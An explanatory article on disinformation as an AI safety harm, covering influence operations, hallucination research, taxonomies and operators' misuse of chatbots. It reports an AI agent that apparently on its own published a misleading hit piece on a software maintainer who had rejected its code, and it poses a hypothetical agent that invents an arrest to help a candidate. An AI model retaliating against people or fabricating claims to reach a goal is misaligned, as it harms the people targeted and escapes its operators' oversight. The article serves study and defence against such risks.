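# Disinformation as an AI Safety Harm: How AI Produces and Spreads It, and How the Risk Is Assessed and Reduced

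## What disinformation is and why AI safety counts it as a harm

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive others. The word became common in English in the 1980s, after the Soviet term *dezinformatsiya* became widely known, though the practice is far older. The intent to deceive distinguishes it from misinformation, which people spread in good faith, and from hallucination, in which an AI model presents a false statement as fact without being asked to.

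Much disinformation is spread through influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience, regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. By that definition, a ministry that invents two hundred citizens to post accurate crime figures is running an influence operation. Disinformation can also spread without one, as when a politician lies on television under their own name.

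Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, began working seriously on disinformation around 2019, when language models started to write text that could pass for a person's. These models can write falsehoods on request and help run disinformation campaigns. They can also find falsehoods that someone planted for them and repeat these to users who trust their answers.

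### A campaign from before AI

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret American experiments with a biological weapon. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) reprints a 1985 passage in which the KGB stated this goal. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, joined the campaign and used the codename "Denver" for it. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the two services used forged documents and inaccurate testimony from supposed experts to claim that the virus originated at Fort Detrick, a US military research site in Maryland.

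The story went public on 30 October 1985 in the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, under the headline "Panic in the West". Its author cited a July 1983 article in *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper, which the KGB had probably planted as well. The earliest conclusive evidence of the operation is a September 1985 document from a Bulgarian archive, and the KGB's own foreign intelligence archive has never opened to researchers.

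Much of the material was true. AIDS was real and spreading fast, and Fort Detrick did have a history of military biological research. The virus did originate in Africa, and many Africans resented what they heard as Western blame for the pandemic. East Carolina University describes how the KGB and its allies deliberately exploited that resentment by offering another explanation. Citing *Patriot* as if it were independent confirmation was misleading. The outright falsehood was fairly narrow, consisting of a link between the laboratory and the virus and the forged papers that supported it. Many of the claims in such a story would therefore pass a line-by-line fact-check.

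The belief persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 2005 study cited by Goldstein and colleagues, 27% of African Americans still believed that the US government had created the virus in a laboratory. They present this as a case where researchers can trace an operation's impact. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a survey of how many people hold a belief doesn't show how many of them hold it because of the KGB.

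### How a language model writes

The KGB needed forgers, agents and friendly editors to produce and spread disinformation. A language model supplies only the text, but does so very cheaply.

A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. To write, the software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the passage is complete. In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of human writing and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers used to calculate the probabilities, to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually came next. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2, an early example, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages solely to predict the next word.

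This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The model often produces true sentences because much of its training text is true. But Goldstein and colleagues point out that a false claim many people believe may be just as likely a continuation as the correct one. The training text also contains a lot of fiction. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A model whose training ended before COVID-19 will produce a plausible answer if someone asks about the disease, even though it has no information about it. In both cases the grammar is fine, so a reader who judges by fluency gets no warning that the text is unreliable.

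Developers have since also trained models to follow instructions, rewarded factually correct answers, and let models search the web before replying. These steps make ordinary answers more accurate, but they do much less to stop a user who deliberately asks for a falsehood, because writing a clear false paragraph takes the same skill as writing a clear true one. This helps an operator, the person or organisation running an influence operation, who no longer needs a writer who believes the claims.

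### The harms

The obvious harm of disinformation is false belief. People act on what they think is true about a vaccine, a war or a neighbour, and an operation can plant a new belief or harden an existing one. An operator can also distract people by flooding a discussion with irrelevant or alternative stories, which may keep them from noticing an unwelcome fact even if nobody believes the stories. Goldstein and colleagues write that such operations have so far been limited by money and staff, the quality of the messages, and the risk that platforms discover the accounts. Cheap, fluent, varied text from AI affects all these limits, which is a large part of why AI safety covers disinformation.

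Election interference made governments pay attention to disinformation. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg, posed as Americans online. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they used targeted advertisements and deliberately falsified news articles, tried to deceive tens of millions of social media users, and provoked real events on American streets. CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought* covers research by the University of Oxford and the analysis company Graphika showing that the IRA also targeted turnout by encouraging Black voters to boycott the election or follow incorrect voting procedures. False voting instructions can prevent people from casting a valid vote even when their political opinions stay the same.

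AI-generated text can also enter the channels citizens use to tell the state what they want. Goldstein and colleagues describe a Harvard medical student who submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019, as if ordinary citizens had written them. Volunteers could not tell them from human comments. In a later field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics and at the same rate on others. Officials who use such messages to judge what the public wants could hear mainly from whoever generates the most of them.

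Some disinformation operations target individuals. Supporters of the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against activists' Twitter accounts, in a campaign that Twitter removed in 2021. Harassers have attacked journalists with deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or videos of real people. In these cases, who sees a fabrication matters more than how many people see it, since it can do serious damage even if it reaches only the target's employer or family.

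The last harm is that people who know convincing fakes exist start to doubt genuine material. Goldstein and colleagues cite survey experiments in which educating people about deepfakes made them more likely to mistake real videos for fakes. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing authentic evidence as fabricated, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend. A clumsy disinformation operation can add as much to the doubt as a skilled one, because its exposure also makes people suspicious. A society with little trust responds more slowly to a crisis, which is the only aim of some operators.

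The size of these effects in practice is much harder to determine, because researchers usually have to rely on counts of clicks and shares, which are poor measures of influence.

### How the concern entered AI safety

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of the model, saying it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and the automatic production of abusive or faked posts. It said such technologies were lowering the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns. OpenAI added that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, although lost trust is itself one of the harms of disinformation.

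The model was weak by later standards. It took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit only about half the samples were reasonable. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. In May 2019 it chose what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from small to large and studying misuse between releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that four sizes came out over nine months. Some researchers objected to the delay, while others still recommend the method. The episode made disinformation something a developer might weigh before publishing a model, even one that nobody had built for propaganda.

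OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 but kept it behind a controlled interface. It gave free access to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wanted to know how useful the model would be to a disinformation campaign. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested it on six kinds of writing common in such campaigns and published the results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. GPT-3 did best at writing many varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a different point of view, though that test was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not say how potential followers would respond. A person working with the model took only minutes to produce credible messages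 aimed at particular racial or religious groups, and the model readily used stereotypes and racist language.

The persuasion test relied most on human judgement. Survey respondents read five short messages about sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, and the share opposed to sanctions doubled. Because of that selection, the result shows what a human and a model achieved together and is only weak evidence of what the model would have achieved alone. The researchers viewed their findings as a whole the same way. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes them as writing that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire IRA, an operation that had employed hundreds of people. They predicted a tool that would let such staff write far more, at moderate to high quality. They called an automated future plausible but not inevitable,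 and considered their results a low estimate because a hostile state would have more resources and fewer scruples.

Goldstein and colleagues then tried to cover the whole problem in a January 2023 paper, which came out of a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET, and a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They sorted their predictions by actors, behaviour and content, a scheme Camille François had introduced in 2019. As text became cheaper to produce, they expected a larger and more varied set of actors to run operations, and firms that sell influence for hire to become more prominent. They expected campaigns to grow in scale and to adopt new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one target at a time. The writing would be more convincing in the target's own language and culture. It would also be harder to detect, because operations would no longer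 need to paste identical text across many accounts, which is how platforms had often caught them.

A small calculation supports the point about cost. Suppose a person can write *h* posts an hour or review *r* machine-written posts an hour, and a share *p* of the machine's posts is usable. Writing one post by hand takes 1/*h* hours. With a model, the reviewer must read 1/*p* posts on average to find a usable one, which takes 1/(*p* × *r*) hours. If running the model costs next to nothing, it saves money whenever

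*r* / *h* > 1 / *p*

If one post in five is usable, using the model is cheaper than writing by hand once a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. That condition is easy to meet, and better models make it easier by raising *p*. But this calculation covers only the writing. Accounts, personas and an audience also cost money, and a language model does not make all of them cheap.

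Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that people running influence operations would find language models useful, but unsure exactly how. They thought much depended on when easy tools for generating text would reach the public, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks before their paper appeared. What may be the clearest reason for AI developers to care also comes from this paper, which notes that abilities useful for influence can emerge as side effects of making models larger and more general. If those abilities include sustained persuasion, many AI projects carry the risk regardless of what their creators intend. Goldstein and colleagues also conceded that influence operations can succeed without AI and that a post is no less truthful because a machine wrote it, so the concern is mostly about volume, cost and who can take part.

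### Four points of intervention

To run a disinformation operation with a language model, an operator needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread its output, and an audience that the content can influence. Defenders can intervene at each of these four points, and Goldstein and colleagues organised their survey of countermeasures around them.

| Point of intervention | Examples of measures | Main difficulties |
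|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Train models to be more factual; make their output detectable; restrict training data or AI chips | Operators can turn to other models, and wealthy states can build their own |
| Access to the model | Restrict uses and users; agree norms for releasing models; guard against theft | Providers lose customers by being strict, and models already public stay public |
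| Spread of content | Platforms and AI companies trace AI text together; users prove they are human; files carry signed records of their origin | Copied text leaves such records behind, and determined operators can pass the human checks |
| Formation of belief | Teach media literacy; give readers AI tools that help them check claims | Warnings can reduce trust in genuine content, and the tools may have biases of their own |

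The paper rates each measure on four criteria: whether it is technically possible, whether institutions would and could adopt it, what damage it might do, and how much it would help. No measure did well on all four. For example, removing all AI text from the internet would work very well but is impossible, while warning people about AI text is easy but achieves little.

Making a model factually accurate would not be enough to prevent its use for disinformation. Most successful operations build on a kernel of truth, as the AIDS campaign did. An accurate model could still help an operator select true facts, slant them and publish them under a false name, and its accuracy might even make the result more persuasive.

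Controls on access have a different weakness because they help only if most providers adopt them, and every provider has a commercial reason not to. They can also fail quickly. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. CSET had already advised defenders to focus on the third point, the fake accounts and other infrastructure that carry the messages, because it judged that GPT-3's text blended in too well for anyone to police authorship.

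Much of the later research follows this layout. At the first two points, researchers test what models will write and whether restrictions stop operators or merely send them to openly available models. Researchers who study the spread of content look at how to recognise a coordinated campaign and how much text a detector needs before it can attribute any of it to a machine. Those who study belief examine how far AI text persuades people and which corrections help. The layout is built around an operator who takes text from a model and carries it to an audience, which leaves a gap now that many people put their questions to a chatbot directly. Goldstein and colleagues gave only a few lines to the possibility that operators might manipulate harmless chatbots into spreading propaganda.

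An assessor first classifies the case or system, because an honest error, a model's own mistake and a deliberate deception call for different responses. The assessor then works out what AI contributed, since many operations would have run much the same without it. The next step is to check whether chatbots, search tools and feeds are passing on falsehoods, and whether a model will write disinformation on request. Experiments can show whether such text changes minds, and evidence from real campaigns can show whether it does so outside the laboratory. Once the assessor knows roughly how large the problem is, they can turn to detecting coordinated campaigns, then to verifying content and correcting false beliefs. Rules for developers, platforms and political campaigns come last because they should be based on the findings of the earlier steps.

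## Telling disinformation from misinformation, hallucination and deception by AI

The wording of a false claim rarely shows whether it is disinformation, misinformation, hallucination or deception by AI. The same sentence can come from a liar, someone who believes it, or a model with no information on the subject. An assessor can tell these cases apart by asking four questions in order.

1. Is the claim false or misleading? A claim can mislead even if every word is true. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind, note that leaving out critical information can create a harmful false belief. If the claim is neither false nor misleading, it isn't disinformation, though someone may still be spreading it covertly.
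2. Did anyone intend to deceive? This includes people far back in the chain, such as the author of a page that a chatbot later read. If nobody did, the claim is misinformation when a person made the error and a hallucination when a model did.
3. Who had the intention: the operator, the person who shared the claim, or possibly the model itself?
4. How did the falsehood enter the output? A model may have filled a gap in its knowledge, written the claim on request, absorbed it in training, or copied it from a page it found.

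Intent is usually the hardest question to answer because there is seldom direct evidence of it. Assessors infer it from conduct, such as hiding an identity, running many accounts, or repeating a claim after a correction. When the evidence is insufficient, it is better to record the intent as unknown than to guess.

### One false sentence, five routes

In an invented example, a voter reads, "Police arrested Clara Venn, a candidate for mayor, on Tuesday for buying votes." No such arrest took place. The table shows five ways this sentence could have reached the voter. In one of them, the author is an AI agent, a system that acts towards a goal by itself, for instance by publishing posts or running code.

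| What happened | Who meant to deceive | Classification | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter asks a chatbot about Venn, and the model, which has little data on her, guesses | Nobody | Hallucination | Train and score models so that they admit ignorance; let them check reliable sources |
| An operator asks a model to write up the arrest as local news | The operator | Disinformation | Train the model to refuse; close the operator's account; remove the personas that post the story |
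| An operator puts the story on a fake news site, and a chatbot finds and repeats it | The operator | Disinformation, through a planted falsehood | Rank sources better; exclude the site; publish reliable pages on the subject |
| A voter believes the story and forwards it to relatives | Not the voter | Misinformation | Correct it quickly, without punishing the voter |
| An agent with the goal of helping Venn's rival invents the arrest and posts it | No person; researchers dispute whether a model can | Deception by AI | Require human approval before posting; limit the agent's permissions; make a named person answerable |

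A remedy for one route often doesn't work for another. Teaching a model to admit ignorance won't stop an operator who already knows that the arrest never happened. Training it to refuse harmful requests won't stop it from repeating the fake news site's claims to the voter, because the voter's question is innocent and the model has a page that appears to answer it.

The voter can't tell a guess from a planted falsehood, because the chatbot reports the arrest in both cases. An assessor can ask the same question several times in fresh conversations, with web search on and off. If the details change each time, the model is probably guessing. If the story stays the same with search on and disappears with search off, it probably came from a web page, and the next step is to find out who published it.

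One sentence can also take several of these routes in turn. An operator might have a model write the story and publish it on the fake site. A chatbot then repeats it to a voter, who shares it. The story is disinformation from the operator and misinformation from the voter, so the assessor should classify each step separately.

### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

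The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such errors to both stages of training. They prove that the first stage, pretraining on a huge body of text, leads a model to make errors even if every statement in that text is true. Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must also write badly:

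error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible but wrong ones. For birthdays *V*/*E* is very small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures the model's miscalibration, which is how far its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a badly calibrated model could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but pretraining doesn't produce one because it would imitate human writing very poorly.

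Birthdays are especially hard because no pattern connects them to anything else. The model has either seen the date or it hasn't. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed altogether. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already applied this idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later paper extends it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound for birthdays is a little lower:

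error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share that appears once and *N* the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, perfect calibration and *s* at 20%, the bound comes to about 18%. The same reasoning suggests that a model will make more mistakes about an obscure candidate for mayor than about a president, whose life the press has described thousands of times.

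Some hallucinations have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. Models receive text in chunks, in this case something like "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also reproduce errors from their training text, including conspiracy theories. Old disinformation can therefore reappear in an answer and look like a hallucination, so an assessor has to ask where a falsehood came from even when the model seems to be its only source.

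After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Developers who want their models to rank highly therefore have an incentive to train them to guess.

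Their remedy is to state a confidence target in each test question. The model would get one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and it pays to answer only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside all the tests that reward guessing.

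The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how many of a given chatbot's hallucinations the scoring causes. Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls them structurally inevitable and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues counter that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know". They find errors inevitable only for well-calibrated pretrained models, so the rate in a finished product depends partly on what its developer chooses to reward.

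The harm from a model's errors doesn't fall in proportion to its error rate. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate one.

### Whether a model can intend to deceive

A model can guess a birthday without any purpose, but it is harder to classify an agent's behavior when it invents an arrest because the story helps its side. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that even ordinary falsehoods from language models should be called bullshit rather than hallucinations. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to misrepresent it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. In the paper's view, language models are indifferent to truth in this way, and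 using the term helps people predict what they will do.

Frankfurt's account does include an intention, however. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that the bullshitter may not mean to deceive anyone about the facts but necessarily tries to deceive them about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues therefore separate "soft" bullshit, which needs only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also needs an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose. They are sure only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. In a sentence reprinted in a July 2024 correction, they doubt that chatbots have any intentions at all.

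One reply is that models aren't wholly indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's answers and internal activations carry information about whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. Developers also reward correct answers, which has reduced the number of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models repeat. But a model trained on tests that reward guessing will still confidently give a date it has no evidence for, which is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. The word therefore fits an invented birthday better than a model's answer about Einstein's, which appears many times in the training text.

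Another reply is to define deception without reference to a mind. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that "deception" may be the best word when a model's output causes a false belief. That definition is too broad for classifying cases, because it covers both an honest mistake about traffic rules and a planned fraud. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of AI risks built at MIT, instead counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. On that definition, software can deceive intentionally if deceiving serves its goal. Weidinger and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment in which two agents, trained to negotiate in ordinary language, learnt to deceive although nobody had designed them to. Shao, by contrast, holds that AI has neither intent nor awareness of what it knows, and warns that remedies such as fact-checking often assume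 a communicator who means something.

An assessor can learn a lot by testing whether the agent's falsehoods change with its goal, even though the philosophical question of whether models have beliefs is still open. For example, one could run the agent again with the same facts but tell it to help Venn instead of her rival. If the arrest disappears from its posts, the invention probably served the goal. If the arrest appears either way, the agent is probably just making an error.

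Talking about a model's intentions also carries a risk. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when people treat a system like a person, they may hold it responsible and overlook its developers. A report on the invented arrest should therefore name whoever deployed the agent, even if that person never asked it to lie.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, apparently without being told to. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project required a human who understood the code to take part in every contribution. According to his account in The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent published the post after he closed its request to change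 the code.

The programmer Simon Willison reported the exchange the same day. In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor performance improvement and says that when the request was closed, the agent replied with a link to its post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that the task was open only to human contributors. So there is good evidence that the agent's account published the post and that the accusation was at least misleading, since the project's rule applied to every agent.

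It is harder to establish whether a person was behind the attack. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but noted that its operator could have told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way.

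The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and rotated between several AI models. The Decoder also reports that the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

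That denial comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is filed under an incident whose title still includes the word "Allegedly". The most defensible classification is a misleading attack by an agent, with no known human intention to deceive. The agent's strategy is also uncertain, because it may have been imitating angry posts written after a rejection. Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than many people think. If someone did, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace, and if nobody did, software attacked a person who stood in its way without being told to. He wants rules that identify agents and make their operators liable.

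In its coverage, Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error and its reporter apologised. The quotations were hallucinations when the tool produced them and became misinformation when the site published them in good faith. A public correction was the right remedy, and it was possible because readers knew who was responsible.

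### True claims, leaks and satire

Suppose that police really had arrested Venn, and that a foreign operator spread the news through hundreds of invented local residents. This would be an influence operation but not disinformation, because the claim is true. The European Union calls such activity foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which it defines by manipulative behaviour rather than by whether the content is false. Investigators can therefore act against the invented residents without determining whether the arrest happened. However, the definition leaves out a domestic operator who does the same thing, and it doesn't cover a chatbot's unintentional error.

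Some writers use a further term, malinformation, for true information that someone spreads to cause harm. IBM's *AI misinformation* gives the example of sharing confidential information without permission. But a journalist who exposes a bribe also publishes true, confidential information knowing that it will hurt someone, so an authority that treats malinformation as similar to disinformation gains an excuse to suppress accurate reporting. The term also groups together privacy breaches, harassment and facts stripped of their context, which need different remedies. Naming the specific wrong is clearer. If someone leaks Venn's medical records, that is a breach of privacy, and if they quote one line to suggest an illness she doesn't have, the claim is misleading and the ordinary procedure covers it.

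Satire is false on purpose, but its author expects readers to get the joke. Shao describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Nobody meant to deceive. The falsehood entered through a web page, as a planted one would, but excluding the site would penalise its publisher for a harmless joke. It would be better for the search system to recognise satire and label it. Disinformation operators can also call a fabrication satire after someone exposes it, so an assessor should check whether the original audience had any sign that it was a joke.

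### How three taxonomies divide these harms

Organisations that assess AI risk usually start from a published list. Three common ones would place the story of Venn's arrest as follows.

| Route | NIST | Slattery and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's guess | Confabulation | False or misleading information | Misinformation harms |
| Operator's request | Information integrity | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Malicious uses |
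| Planted article | Between information integrity and information security | Spans misinformation, misuse and security | Misinformation harms, if the article was in the training data |
| Sharing in good faith | Information integrity | No clear place for the sharer | No clear place for the sharer |
| Agent's invention | No clear place | AI pursuing its own goals | Touched on under human-computer interaction |

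The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists twelve risks. NIST prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination" and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software. It distinguishes disinformation from misinformation by the intent to deceive or harm. Even someone who believes the arrest story would therefore be a source of disinformation if they spread it to hurt Venn.

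The profile also suggests sorting risks into malfunction, misuse and effects on society. It puts information integrity under misuse, even though information integrity includes misinformation caused by a model's own errors. Planted articles fall between information integrity and information security. NIST's information security heading covers tampering with training data and hidden instructions in web pages, but a fake news story that a chatbot merely retrieves is neither. If an organisation has separate security and content teams, neither may take responsibility for such stories. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, which helps explain why the profile has no obvious place for an agent that lies to reach a goal.

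Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and classified them by type of harm, in 24 subdomains, and by cause. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. This classification comes closest to the four questions. The literature is split fairly evenly on responsibility, with 42% of the risks attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans. But each risk gets only one entry for its cause. A planted article needs both an operator and a chatbot, so it is filed under "other", along with cases where the source was unclear. The definition of intent also does not specify whose expectations count when an agent does something its designers never foresaw.

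Weidinger and colleagues draw the clearest line between a model that gives false information and a person who misuses a model. Their 2021 list of 21 risks in six areas marks false information from models as already observed and cheaper disinformation as only anticipated. They wrote it before chatbots routinely searched the web, and they deliberately excluded systems that combine text with images and abilities they thought were several years away. The list therefore omits deepfakes and most of what agents now do.

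None of these lists measures how serious a particular case is. Slattery and colleagues say that their repository doesn't capture the likelihood or severity of risks, and that they haven't tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks consistently. Two assessors using the same list could label Venn's arrest differently, so it helps to record the evidence for each of the four answers alongside the label.

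## Tracing what AI does in a disinformation campaign

Once an assessor knows that an operator is behind a case, the next step is to work out what AI added to it. This is usually called uplift, meaning the harm or capability that AI adds beyond what the same actor could manage without it. A ministry that already employs two hundred propagandists may gain little from a chatbot, while one person working alone may become able to produce as much as a small newsroom. Measuring uplift properly would require running the same campaign with and without the model, which nobody can do with a real operation. The practical method is to divide the campaign into stages and ask who used to do the work at each one, what the model does now, and what the operator still lacks.

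AI companies have the best view of the early stages because they can see what operators ask for before anything is public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose operators used Claude, the company's family of models. Four of them cover most of the ground:

- A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, produced daily material for the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017.
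- A platform for manipulating elections targeted voters in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it.
- Four account holders, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to prepare copy for Russian state media.
- People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used it to plan and supply what they called a "soft war".

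These cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic picked them as the most notable it had found, and it has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abusers. It also can't see what happens to the material once an operator copies it elsewhere. Some of the figures come from the operators' own documents, and the operators may have exaggerated to please a client or a superior.

### Planning and audience research

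Planning a large campaign used to take an office full of people. The Iranian users had Claude write much of what such an office produces, including operating manuals, systems of personas, lists of targets and schedules for amplifying posts. The operator in Bangui used Claude to manage staff. Claude drafted job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote criteria for judging employees' articles. The operator scored the articles against those criteria, then had Claude recommend whom to keep and whom to fire.

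Anthropic estimates that producing the Iranian documents without AI would have taken a fully staffed programme office. The institutions already had staff, so AI may mostly have made the work faster. People still chose the aims. The reused templates in Bangui suggest that the operator did most of the planning before using Claude, and a Kenyan operator who requested posts in batches of 50 had already decided on the political message.

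Audience research has also changed, though perhaps less than some descriptions imply. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) write in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a paper from NATO's strategic communications centre, that campaigns between 2016 and 2020 targeted broad demographic categories, whereas AI-enabled ones map psychological vulnerabilities and analyse sentiment in real time. The Malaysian platform's operators used a simpler method. They loaded census data, electoral data and millions of voter records into the platform, and used them to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty.

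Another of Anthropic's cases comes closer to individual targeting. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) cites leaked documents indicating that the Chinese company GoLaxy monitors particular users' sentiments and generates content to suit them.

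The operator still has to get the data and can't tell from a good profile what message would work. None of these cases includes evidence that targeted messages persuaded more people than untargeted ones would have.

### Personas, text and images

Fake accounts in the earlier period had thin, static backstories, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia. Now a model can write a biography for each account, and an image generator can create a face for it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote at length in their work reports about keeping accounts credible and what to do when a platform closes them, which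 shows that these tasks remained difficult even though a model can easily invent many personas.

Writing and translation are probably where AI replaces the most labour. Staff used to type each post or paste the same text across many accounts, and their mistakes in foreign languages often exposed them. At the Russian state-media desks, Claude turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, wrote Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and produced tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for RT. The Malaysian operators ran a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", using local reports that the model had rewritten. They also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets with the source removed. The Iranian network worked in six languages and planned for 20. In Bangladesh, a single operator used a program that requested 15 headlines and three false stories at a time, and collected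 at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English. This limits automated campaigns, but it also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking in the same languages. A campaign's operator can get around this by hiring a local speaker, but that may be harder for a moderator who oversees dozens of languages.

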